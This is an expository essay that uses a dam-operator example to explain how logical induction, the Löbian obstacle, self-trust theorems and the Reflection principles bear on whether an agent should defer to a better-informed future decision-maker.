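# Can Logical Induction Make an Agent Defer to a More Capable Future Decision-Maker?

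## What is the problem, and how does logical induction model it?

Delegation becomes a theoretical problem when the party who will decide later knows more, or reasons better, than the party who must choose now whether to hand over the decision. Suppose a dam engineer must decide on Monday evening how the spillway gates will be controlled on Tuesday. She can lock them at a setting she chooses, or leave them to Tuesday's operator, who will have the results of an overnight flood simulation. The rainfall readings are already loaded and the program is deterministic, so the output is effectively fixed, but nobody has computed it yet. The engineer is the *present agent*, the limited agent that must decide now. The operator is the *future decision-maker*, the more capable agent that will act later. The engineer *defers* if she prefers that his opinion, rather than hers, settle the matter.

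If she could work out on Monday which setting the operator will choose and whether it is a good one, she could lock the gates at that setting herself and would have no need of him. Any reasons she has to leave the gates alone must therefore be more general: he will have the simulation, he reads simulations competently, and he too wants the town to stay dry. Abram Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, uses the term *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for trusting another agent in this way, without a detailed forecast of its actions. Earlier work avoided the difficulty by using reflective oracles, imaginary machines on which a program can look up the output of any computation, including its own. Trust is easy to establish on such a machine because an agent can look up what the other will do. Demski sets those results aside because no real computer can provide this ability.

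*Robust Delegation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, makes the same demand. It says a good account should handle arbitrarily capable successors, whether a successor is a machine that someone builds or the same agent after learning has made it far smarter. Besides the risk that a successor is malicious, MIRI worries that nobody has defined what it would mean for a successor *not* to be malicious, so there is nothing yet to check for.

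All of this concerns control, meaning whether the engineer locks the gates or would overrule the operator if she could. Coordination is a different problem, because letting the operator decide does not ensure that he does his part in a plan. Suppose a repair crew is due to work on the riverbank on Tuesday morning, and the engineer has promised them that the gates will stay shut until noon. An operator who sees at ten o'clock that opening the gates would do slightly more good than harm will open them. A crew that expects operators to reason this way will not come, and the bank will stay broken. The plan fails even if the operator is wise and well informed and the engineer is content to let him decide.

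The dam example represents several relationships, which Demski lists among the reasons for studying when one agent would choose to modify another. The relationships differ in who is the *principal*, the party whose judgement or aims another agent is supposed to serve.

| Present agent | Future decision-maker | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent today | The same agent after more thought, or a successor it builds | The agent as it is today |
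| People today | An AI system | The people |
| An AI system today | People who have since learned more | The people |

In the last row, unlike the others, the principal is also the party who decides later. Demski treats this row as a model of corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let people correct it, and asks whether the system will interfere with human decisions. The row fits the pattern only when the people will know more about the matter being decided, such as what they themselves want. The top row is the easiest to formalise, because one can stipulate that the later self has the same aims. Demski suspects that researchers could completely solve the version of the problem described in the rest of this section and still learn rather little about people trusting AI, because that version suits agents whose values are already specified.

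### Uncertainty that thinking alone could remove

Ordinary probability theory handles the engineer's ignorance about the simulation badly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with someone who knows a computer's program but not its output. If the input came from a coin toss they did not see, thinking will not help, and they have to look at the coin. But they may know the input and simply not have done the computation, which might be whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even. Then thought alone can and should change their opinion. Uncertainty about what a known computation will output is called *logical uncertainty*. Most real situations mix it with ordinary uncertainty about the world. The engineer, for example, may also doubt the rain gauges.

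She cannot put a probability on the simulation's output in the usual way, because an agent can fully obey the rules of probability only if it already knows all of mathematics. One rule is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that B is true. A true mathematical statement follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", so the agent must be as confident in the digit as in the sum. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

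The best-known argument for those rules has the same problem. It rules out any set of opinions that would let a bookmaker arrange a "Dutch book", a package of bets that wins money from the agent whatever happens. But a bookmaker can do that just by computing a digit that the agent has not computed. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but limit the bookmaker to efficient betting strategies, and require only that no such strategy wins without limit. The rest of their theory follows from this requirement.

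### Prices, proofs and traders

Logical induction uses a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Sentences in this language can make claims about numbers and about programs, such as "this program, given this input, outputs 0". On each day $n$, a market gives every sentence $\phi$ a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1. A share in $\phi$ is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so we can read a price of 0.75 as a probability of 75 per cent.

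If the future decision-maker is a program, "it will open the gates" is one of the sentences traded in the market. Levine (2026) highlights this use of logical induction in *Math for AI Safety*. Programs that read one another's source code can cooperate by searching for a proof that the other will cooperate, but such a search either finds a proof within its time limit or doesn't. An agent facing an unfamiliar program needs a degree of confidence while proofs are still coming in, and the sentence's price provides one.

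Proofs come from the *deductive process*, a growing sequence of finite lists of sentences established as true, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$. In the standard example, day $n$'s list contains every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The process is like a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a shared database. A *settled question* is a sentence that the process eventually proves or refutes, so bets on it pay out. Some sentences never settle because the axioms imply neither them nor their negations.

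A *trader* is a program that produces an order each day to buy and sell sentences, as a function of all the prices up to and including that day's. Garrabrant and colleagues impose two conditions. The program must be efficient in the usual sense, meaning that the time it takes to write its order for day $n$ grows at most polynomially in $n$. The order must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny price change cannot abruptly turn a large purchase into a large sale.

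The construction depends on traders' orders varying continuously with prices. This matters because the market sets its prices based on the orders, and the orders depend on the prices. Take a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at any price under 50 cents and sold it at any other price, there would be no price at which trading stopped. A continuous order that changes from buying to selling must be zero at some price in between, and the market can settle on that price.

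A trader can profit without using any information about the subject it bets on. For example, a trader might only compare the price of $\phi$ with the price of "not not $\phi$", buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. It would profit from any gap between the two prices.

A trader wins against the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. Through day 9, the sentences proved so far still allow a world in which "1 + 1 = 2" is false, so at worst the trader has paid $4.50 for nine worthless shares. On day 10 it holds ten shares that cost $5 in total and are worth $1 each in every remaining world, so it is $5 ahead. Its gain then grows by 50 cents a day, reaching $50 by day 100, though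 it never risked losing more than $4.50.

The general definition copies this example. A *world* is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not". On each day one values the trader's accumulated trades $T_1, \dots, T_n$, cash included, in every world $\mathbb{W}$ that agrees with the list so far. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of all these valuations,

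$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\big(\textstyle\sum_{i \le n} T_i\big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ agrees with } D_n \Big\},$$

has a floor but no ceiling. The floor rules out the gambler's trick of recovering losses with bigger stakes. A trader that bets on ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand may finish every round ahead, but there is no limit to what it puts at risk, and so it does not count.

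A trader also doesn't have to wait for its bets to pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but prove neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ separately. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for five dollars in all. Once the disjunction is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are together worth at least ten dollars, even though nobody will ever learn which sentence is true. The requirement therefore constrains how prices relate to each other even on questions that are never settled, but it restricts much less how the probability is divided between $\phi$ and $\psi$.

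A *logical inductor* is a market, computed by some program, that no efficient trader exploits.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Such a market may not seem possible, because it must avoid being exploited by any of infinitely many efficient traders, each of which can base its trades on the current prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists by building it from three routines.

The construction begins with a list of all the efficient traders, made by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program fails to produce a valid order in time on a given day, it counts as trading nothing that day. Only the first $n$ traders on the list take part on day $n$, so every trader eventually joins.

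Each trader then has one copy for every whole-number budget $b$. Budgeter scales down a copy's orders whenever it could otherwise lose more than $b$ dollars in some world not yet ruled out. TradingFirm gives the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$ and adds all the copies' orders into one. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than two dollars. If any single trader could win without limit, so could the firm, because some copy of that trader would have a budget so large that Budgeter never scales down its orders, and the firm would collect a fixed fraction of that copy's winnings, less at most two dollars. Preventing the firm from winning without limit therefore prevents every trader from doing so.

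MarketMaker takes the firm's order for the day, which is still a function of prices that have not been set, and looks for prices at which the order cannot make money. Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy, lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and keeps it between 0 and 1. Because orders are continuous functions of prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot make money in any world. MarketMaker searches through fractions by brute force until it finds prices so close to a fixed point that the firm can earn at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. These earnings total at most one dollar over all days, so the firm does not exploit the market, and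 hence neither does any efficient trader.

With two traders and one sentence the arithmetic is short. Let an optimist with weight 1/2 order $0.6 - p$ shares at price $p$, and a pessimist with weight 1/4 order $0.3 - p$. The combined order is

$$\tfrac12(0.6 - p) + \tfrac14(0.3 - p),$$

which is zero at $p = 0.5$. At that price the optimist, after weighting, buys a twentieth of a share and the pessimist sells a twentieth. The market price is a compromise that leans towards the heavier trader. When the question settles, one of them gains at the other's expense, and a trader that keeps losing runs through its budgets one after another until it hardly moves prices at all. In this way the market "learns", though no part of it does anything except place or match bets.

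### What holds in the limit, and what may go wrong today

Many theorems describe how the prices behave. The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices obey the rules of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. Prices also reflect patterns before the proofs arrive, which is the most useful property for an agent with limited computing power. Suppose a program can quickly write down a list of true sentences whose proofs get longer and longer, so that the proof of the hundredth might not appear for a million days. The price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ still tends to 1. Otherwise, a trader could get rich by buying these sentences whenever they were cheap and waiting for the proofs.

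When there is no pattern to find, the prices settle on the right odds. For example, if no efficient method predicts the far digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents and stays near there until a computation moves it to zero or a dollar. The digits must be very far out, because an efficient trader can compute the $n$th digit by day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use positions given by the Ackermann function, which soon outgrows anything a polynomial-time program could reach. We would want roughly the same of the engineer on Monday evening, who should give sensible odds on the simulation based on how similar simulations have come out. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a self-trust theorem, by which a logical inductor comes to treat its own later prices as reliable.

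All these results are about what happens eventually. One theorem in the same work shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days, such as setting every price on day 23 to zero. This is because a trader cannot make unlimited profits from finitely many mistakes. So the definition does not guarantee that prices are reasonable on any particular day, even if the market prices things well from some later day onwards.

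In general, no program can calculate when that later date comes. Suppose a program could name, for each sentence and each margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price, if the sentence is a theorem, stays within that margin of 1. Then one could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a day, past the deadline for some margin, on which the price is still too low. One of the searches must succeed, because Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of a non-theorem never converges to 1. But no program can decide theoremhood for axioms as strong as those of arithmetic, so no logical inductor has a computable bound on how long the price of a theorem may take to get close to 1.

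The algorithm is computable, because each day's prices take only a finite number of steps. But it is very slow, because those steps include simulating a growing number of traders and searching through lists of fractions by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out but that has influenced practical methods.

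A more important limitation for delegation is that a logical inductor only produces prices. It does not choose actions or decide which sentences should get more computation. To model the engineer with it, we have to add a rule for making her decisions about gates from those prices.

### Three things that a market might force

A single inductor is enough to study an agent and its own later self, but studying relations between different parties requires more than one. Demski offers a research project on the simplest version through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents the progress of AI, and the question is when one should trust the other. A small group is still working on these questions. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski reports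 that he worked with four mentees in the spring of 2025, that two of them became co-authors of a paper on trust, and that the group still meets weekly.

Such models rest on the hope that an agent that didn't defer would miss available profits, so a market that no efficient trader can exploit would have to defer. Whether this is right depends on which kind of trust the market must guarantee, since "trust" can mean at least three things.

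Deference may mean matching beliefs. On Monday the engineer's odds on a flood equal her best estimate of the odds the operator will give on Tuesday, and if she learned his odds in advance she would adopt them. When an agent falls short of this, one of its prices is wrong, and traders can profit from a wrong price, at least where the question settles. This therefore seems the most likely form of deference for an unexploitable market to force.

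Deference may mean willingness to let the other decide. In this sense, the engineer might agree that the operator's forecast will be better than hers and still lock the gates, out of caution, pride, or a suspicion that he cares less about the town than she does. Her refusal is an action, so it has no market price for traders to exploit. For the market to bear on her decision, it must include sentences about how well each choice would turn out, and bets on those sentences must settle. If she locks the gates, nobody finds out how well his setting would have worked, so bets on it can't settle.

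Or they may mean a joint plan that the other carries out, like the promise to the repair crew. Such a plan can fail even when the market's prices are correct. On Monday the market might put a 95 per cent chance on the operator opening the gates at ten, and if that price is correct, no trader can profit from it. The engineer would know what was likely to go wrong, but she would still need something on the operator's side to make him keep the gates shut until noon.

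## Why does a logical inductor come to trust its own later beliefs?

A logical inductor's prices come to match its best estimate of its later prices. Here the present agent and the future decision-maker are the same program on two days. In the dam example, the engineer herself will come back on Tuesday with the simulation's output. Agents that rely only on proof cannot trust even their own later selves.

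### Why proof is not enough

Suppose the engineer reasons from the same axioms on both days and takes only actions she has already proved safe. On Monday she wants to let her Tuesday self set the gates. She doesn't know which setting she will choose, so she needs a guarantee that, for every setting $s$, if she proves on Tuesday that $s$ is safe, then $s$ is safe.

The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) includes among the pitfalls for a highly intelligent system that reasons by logic. Let $\Sigma$ be a set of axioms at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, let $\Sigma \vdash X$ mean that $\Sigma$ proves $X$, and let $\Box X$ be the sentence "$\Sigma$ proves $X$". Then

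$$\text{if } \Sigma \vdash (\Box X \to X), \text{ then } \Sigma \vdash X.$$

So on Monday the engineer can prove "if I prove that $s$ is safe, then $s$ is safe" only for settings she can already prove safe. To prove this statement for every setting, she would have to prove every setting safe, including the one that floods the town.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose $\Sigma$ proves $\Box X \to X$ but does not prove $X$. Then $\Sigma$ remains consistent if we add "not $X$" to it. The enlarged system proves that $X$ is false and therefore, by $\Box X \to X$, that $\Sigma$ does not prove $X$. This is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent, so the system proves its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's theorem.

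Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for a chain of agents that each build the next. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they showed that an agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own, meaning that it proves strictly fewer statements. Each generation would therefore have to use a weaker theory than the one before. This problem is usually called the *Löbian obstacle*, a name that appears in *Tiling Agents*, a wiki page on the online forum LessWrong.

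Changing the type of agent does not help much. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a machine that rewrites its own code to become more intelligent cannot affirm even that its earlier reasoning was sound. One remedy in that paper is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to prove theorems, which solves the problem only because the machine no longer delegates decisions to its successor. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives the same kind of inconsistency in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy, and constructs two logics that avoid it.

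Logical induction avoids the obstacle by weakening what the agent must establish. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) replace provability with high confidence in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory. The engineer only has to consider a claim at least about 95 per cent likely, given that she will later be more than 95 per cent confident in it. She no longer has to prove that whatever she later proves is true.

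### The price today and the price expected later

Ordinary probability theory already contains a simple form of self-trust. Suppose the engineer thinks on Monday that a rain gauge has a 40 per cent chance of reading high overnight. A high reading would make her 90 per cent sure of a flood, and a low one 15 per cent sure. Then her probability today must be

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.45.$$

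She can do this sum because she knows what she would conclude from each reading. But the rules of probability don't provide a similar sum for her Tuesday opinion about the simulation, because that opinion depends on a computation she hasn't done. In a logical inductor, traders keep current beliefs consistent with the beliefs it expects to hold later.

The results use a *deferral function* $f$ to pick, for each day $n$, the later day $f(n)$ whose beliefs are in question. The function must satisfy $f(n) > n$, and some program must compute $f(n)$ in time polynomial in $f(n)$. The functions $n+1$, $4n$ and $2^n$ all qualify. Because the time allowed grows with $f(n)$ rather than $n$, the later day can be extremely far off.

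The computability condition lets a trader that opens a position on day $n$ recognise day $f(n)$, when it is due to close the position. On day $m$, the trader can run the program for $f$ with each earlier day as input, stop each run after the time allowed for an answer of $m$, and check which runs return $m$. This takes time polynomial in $m$, so the trader still counts as efficient.

We also need expectations, because a later price is a number and not a sentence. Let $X$ be a quantity between 0 and 1 that the axioms fix uniquely, whether or not anyone has computed it. For the engineer it could be the peak water level in the simulation, as a fraction of the dam's height. Garrabrant and colleagues define the inductor's expectation of $X$ on day $n$ as

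$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}X > i/n\text{”}).$$

On day 100, the inductor's expected value of $X$ is the average price of the hundred sentences "$X$ exceeds 0", "$X$ exceeds 0.01" and so on up to "$X$ exceeds 0.99". If $X$ is 0.62, then 62 of them are true. A bundle containing a hundredth of a share in each sentence pays 62 cents, so traders can bet on a quantity just as they bet on a sentence.

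Write $a_n \approx_n b_n$ when the difference between $a_n$ and $b_n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. Let $X_1, X_2, \dots$ be any sequence of such quantities that an efficient program can write down. The theorem on *expected future expectations* is

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X_n) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n)\text{”}\big).$$

The left side is the inductor's estimate of $X_n$ on day $n$. The right side is its estimate, also on day $n$, of what its estimate of $X_n$ will be on day $f(n)$. The expression inside the quotation marks describes a calculation whose result the inductor does not yet have.

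A sentence $\phi_n$ is a special case, in which the quantity is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. This gives the theorem of *no expected net update*:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\text{”}\big).$$

In the limit, the price a logical inductor gives a sentence today is the average of the prices it might give that sentence on day $f(n)$, weighted by the probability it now gives each. If it can predict the later price exactly, it uses that price today.

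### How a trader would profit from a gap

Suppose a share of $\phi$ costs 55 cents today, while the market's expectation of its price on day $f(n)$ is 70 cents. A claim that pays that later price, built as a bundle like the one for the water level, then costs 70 cents. A trader sells one such claim, buys one share of $\phi$, and has 15 cents left over.

On day $f(n)$ the trader sells the share and uses the proceeds to buy back the claim. If $\phi$ has dropped to 5 cents, the share sells for 5 cents and the claim costs 5 cents. If $\phi$ has risen to 98 cents, both are worth 98 cents. Either way the trader ends up with no shares, no debts and its 15 cents, whether or not $\phi$ is true and even if $\phi$ is never settled. If the claim is instead priced below $\phi$, the trader buys the claim and sells $\phi$.

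The trade depends on the claim having about the same price as $\phi$ on day $f(n)$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this separately, by showing that an inductor's expectation of its own *current* price converges to that price. The price is the output of a program, so the deductive process eventually proves what it was. Traders can see the price that day, long before the proof, so they can profit if the claim's price differs from it.

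A gain of 15 cents is not exploitation, which requires unlimited winnings at limited risk. Opening a new position every day doesn't meet that standard either, even though each trade is a good one, because the trader's possible losses grow without limit. Until a position closes, there may be a possible world in which $\phi$ is false and its later price is a dollar, which would leave the trader down 85 cents. If $f(n) = 4n$, then by day 100 the trader has closed the positions from its first 25 days and gained $3.75, but it still has 75 positions open, on which it could lose $63.75. By day 1,000 it could lose ten times as much.

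Garrabrant and colleagues solve this with a trader that tracks its open positions and scales down new ones so that the total at stake never exceeds a fixed limit. Each position that closes frees money for another. If a gap of 15 cents recurred forever, this trader would make unlimited profit at limited risk, which no efficient trader can do against a logical inductor. So a gap of 15 cents, or of any other fixed size, can occur on only finitely many days.

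### Being right on average is not enough

A logical inductor can expect its later price for a sentence to equal today's price on average without trusting that later price. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which today's price of $\phi$ is 50 cents and the inductor is sure that by day $f(n)$ it will have had time to compute whether $\phi$ is true. But it is also sure that it will then set the price to zero if $\phi$ is true and to a dollar if $\phi$ is false. The expected later price is still 50 cents, so a trader can't expect to profit by buying today and selling on day $f(n)$. Yet an agent that expected to react this way should do the opposite of what its later beliefs recommend.

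The theorem of *no expected net update under conditionals* rules this out. Let $w_{f(n)}$ be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on market prices up to day $f(n)$, by a formula that an efficient program can write down. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}X_n \cdot w_{f(n)}\text{”}\big) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n) \cdot w_{f(n)}\text{”}\big).$$

The weight selects the cases of interest. Here, let it be 1 when the later price of $\phi$ is high and 0 when it is low, and let $X_n$ be 1 if $\phi$ is true and 0 if not. For the insane inductor, the left side is zero because it expects that $\phi$ will never be true when its later price is high. The right side is 50 cents because the inductor expects a 50% chance that the later price will be a dollar.

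A trader can exploit this with two contracts that pay nothing if the later price of $\phi$ is low. If that price is high, the first contract pays a dollar if $\phi$ is true, and the second pays the later price itself. The trader buys the first for nothing, because its market price implies it has no chance of paying, and sells the second for 50 cents. The later price is known on day $f(n)$. If it is low, both contracts are worthless. If it is high, the first contract has become an ordinary share in $\phi$, and the trader can sell it for exactly what it costs to buy back the second. The trader keeps the 50 cents in both cases, so a logical inductor cannot go on predicting that it will be perverse.

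The *self-trust* theorem applies the same result to a particular weight. Write $\operatorname{Ind}_{\delta}(x > p)$ for a softened test of whether $x$ exceeds $p$, which is 0 if it doesn't and 1 if it clearly does, and write $\mathbb{1}(\phi)$ for the quantity that is 1 if $\phi$ is true and 0 if it is false. Let $a_n \gtrsim_n b_n$ mean that any amount by which $a_n$ falls short of $b_n$ tends to zero. Then for thresholds $p_n$ and softening widths $\delta_n > 0$ that efficient programs can supply,

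$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{1}(\phi_n) \cdot \operatorname{Ind}_{\delta_n}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n)\text{”}\big) \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n \cdot \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\operatorname{Ind}_{\delta_n}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n)\text{”}\big).$$

This follows from the conditional theorem, which lets us replace $\mathbb{1}(\phi_n)$ on the left with the later price of $\phi_n$. Wherever the weight is positive, that price exceeds $p_n$, so the left side is at least $p_n$ times the expected weight.

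Dividing both sides by the expected weight gives a rough version that is easier to read:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

Suppose that "the simulation shows a flood" costs 30 cents today. Given only that the price will later be above 95 cents, the inductor assigns a probability of at least about 95 per cent to the simulation showing a flood. It needs no other information about the simulation's result or the reasoning that will move the price, so this is the sort of general reason the engineer needed.

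The division is informative only if the expected weight stays away from zero. If the market's probability that the price will pass 95 cents approaches zero, both sides of the inequality do too. The permitted error can then be as large as the quantities being compared, so the theorem doesn't limit their ratio.

The result is one-sided because "above 95 cents" includes 96 cents and 99.9 cents. The right estimate is an average over all the later prices in that range, so it is at least 0.95 and may be higher. The conditional theorem also gives an upper bound of about $p$ on the present estimate if the later price will be below $p$. A narrow band of later prices bounds the estimate from above and below. Total trust has the same one-sided form as the original result. It means expecting every quantity to be at least $t$ given that the expert's estimate of it is at least $t$.

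### Why the threshold must be soft

The softened test is

$$\operatorname{Ind}_{\delta}(x > p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \le p,\\ (x-p)/\delta & \text{if } p < x \le p + \delta,\\ 1 & \text{if } x > p + \delta. \end{cases}$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the weight is 0 up to a price of 95 cents, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 96 cents. The theorem would be false with a simpler, sharp test that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

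Sharp self-trust fails for sentences about their own prices. Let $\chi$ be the sentence "on day $f(n)$, my price will be below 50 cents". Given that its later price is 50 cents or more, $\chi$ is certainly false, but sharp self-trust would require the inductor to consider it at least 50 per cent likely. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that a good reasoner should not satisfy the sharp version. The later market does not use exact knowledge of the later price when it sets that price, and here that knowledge is enough to determine that $\chi$ is false. So the present agent can do better than its future self on paradoxes if it knows the future self's exact opinion.

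Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a sentence on the day it refers to tends to the threshold it mentions. They compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow, you will be less than 80 per cent confident in this very claim. Becoming sure of either answer makes that answer wrong, so your confidence ends up too close to 80 per cent for you to tell which side the scanner will find it on. The market's price likewise ends up so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can tell which side it will be on.

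The soft test handles this case. With a threshold of 0.5, the later price of $\chi$ is so close to the threshold that the weight is nearly zero, and the self-trust inequality becomes roughly $0 \ge 0.5 \times 0$, which holds trivially. With a threshold of 0.49 and a width of 0.005, the weight reaches 1 at a price of 49.5 cents, so a price of about 50 cents gets full weight. The inductor assigns $\chi$ a probability of about 50 per cent, which is more than 49 per cent, as the theorem requires. The present estimate is therefore about one half if the later price is extremely close to 50 cents, but about zero if the price is exactly 50 cents.

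The rules for traders also require this softness, because a trader's orders may not jump as prices change. A trader that enforces the conditional theorem therefore has to trade in proportion to the weight on day $f(n)$. With a sharp test, its order would jump from nothing at a price just below 50 cents to a full share at a price just above.

This also helps explain how the inductor avoids the Löbian obstacle. Let $X$ be "1 = 2". If an agent proves "if I prove that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", then by Löb's theorem it can prove that 1 = 2. For the inductor, the later price of "1 = 2" tends to zero, so a threshold of 0.95 gives $0 \ge 0.95 \times 0$ in the limit, which is true but doesn't constrain the price of "1 = 2".

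The inductor also becomes confident that its own axioms lead to no contradiction in proofs of limited length. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, if the axioms are consistent, the price of "no proof of a contradiction has $g(n)$ or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as $n$ grows, for any computable function $g$, however fast it grows. The same is true of any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even a stronger one. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic can therefore gain this confidence about ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents could vouch only for weaker theories. But the price of the claim that the axioms are consistent, with no limit on proof length, does not converge to 1.

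### No date, no other agent, no choice

All four theorems describe a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the inductor acquires these properties "in a timely manner", but they define this to mean only that for every margin of error there is some day after which the error stays within it. That day may differ for each sequence of sentences and each deferral function, and they give no bound on how late it may be. Their proof that no program can bound how long theorems take to approach a price of 1 does not by itself rule out a computable bound for self-trust.

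The resale trade can put very little pressure on today's price to match the expected later price. With $f(n) = 4n$ and one position open at a time, a trader that starts on day 1 completes its fifth round on day 1,024 and its tenth after about a million days, having made $1.50 in total. The algorithm's limit on the trading firm's profits also limits what each trader can win, but only loosely. If the twentieth trader on the list has a budget of one dollar, its weight in the firm is $2^{-21}$ and its total winnings are capped at $3 \times 2^{21}$ dollars, or about six million. At 15 cents a round, that allows about 42 million rounds. The cap does not determine when those rounds occur, so the two prices could agree for a billion days and then differ again.

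The theorems therefore offer little to an agent facing a single decision. They concern infinite sequences of questions, and a market remains a logical inductor after any finite number of days of bad prices. The engineer has only one simulation and one Monday evening, and the theorems don't ensure that her prices are already trustworthy.

The theorems also cover only the inductor's own future. On day $f(n)$ the trader resells $\phi$ at the price its claim refers to, because both belong to the same market. If the claim referred to the operator's estimate instead, then on Tuesday the trader would receive the engineer's market price for its share and owe the operator's figure, and nothing in the resale argument guarantees that those two numbers are equal. Even when the engineer is her own successor, the quoted sentence describes a particular program. If someone changed her program overnight,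 the theorems would still be true of the program she had in mind on Monday, but a different program would make Tuesday's decision.

Finally, the theorems constrain beliefs, not actions. The engineer may put the chance of a flood at 50 per cent on Monday and rightly expect to be almost certain either way by Tuesday. Her prices satisfy all four theorems whether she lets her Tuesday self decide what to do with the gates or locks them before she goes home on Monday.

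## When is it rational to let a better-informed agent decide?

The engineer can reasonably leave the gates to the operator if she expects his choice to turn out at least as well as hers. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) works out what she must believe about him to expect this in every decision they might face. The paper calls the party who may deserve deference "the expert", which could be a better-informed colleague, a person's later self or a body of evidence.

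Their model has a finite list of possible worlds, and each world fixes both the facts and what the expert thinks about them. The present agent doesn't know which world she is in, so she is unsure what the expert thinks. Her own probabilities are $\pi$, and the expert's are $P$, which equals $P_w$ in world $w$. We assume for now that the two agents want the same things. Both obey the rules of probability exactly, so the model has no logical uncertainty, and the engineer has to treat the simulation's output like a coin toss whose result is hidden.

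### Copying the expert's opinions

One answer is that the engineer should take over the expert's probabilities as soon as she learns them. Philosophers call this *Reflection*:

$$\pi(A \mid P = \rho) = \rho(A) \quad \text{for every claim } A.$$

On the supposition that the expert's probabilities are $\rho$, the present agent gives every claim the probability that $\rho$ gives it.

Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection principle in 1984 for a person's own later opinions, a version that Spohn (2023) calls the forward-looking reflection principle. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that his judgement would fail when he heard the sirens. Ulysses was right to have his crew tie him to the mast, and he should not have adopted in advance the opinions he expected to hold then. So Reflection can only apply to someone whose judgement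 one already respects.

It has a worse problem, which arises even with excellent judges. Suppose two operators, Rosa and Tom, have read the flood simulation differently, and exactly one of them, "the expert", has read it correctly. The engineer thinks each is equally likely to be the expert. Rosa is 90 per cent sure that she is, and Tom is 80 per cent sure that he is. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert *modest*, meaning that it is not certain its own opinions are the expert's.

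Now suppose the expert's opinions are Rosa's. Only Rosa holds those opinions, so on this supposition the engineer must be certain that Rosa is the expert. But Reflection requires the engineer to adopt Rosa's probabilities, and Rosa is only 90 per cent sure that she is the expert. The engineer cannot be both 100 and 90 per cent sure, so nobody can satisfy Reflection while leaving open that the expert might be modest. Yet it seems possible to defer to a good judge who has some self-doubt.

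Ned Hall and David Lewis proposed a repair in 1994, now usually called *New Reflection*:

$$\pi(A \mid P = \rho) = \rho(A \mid P = \rho).$$

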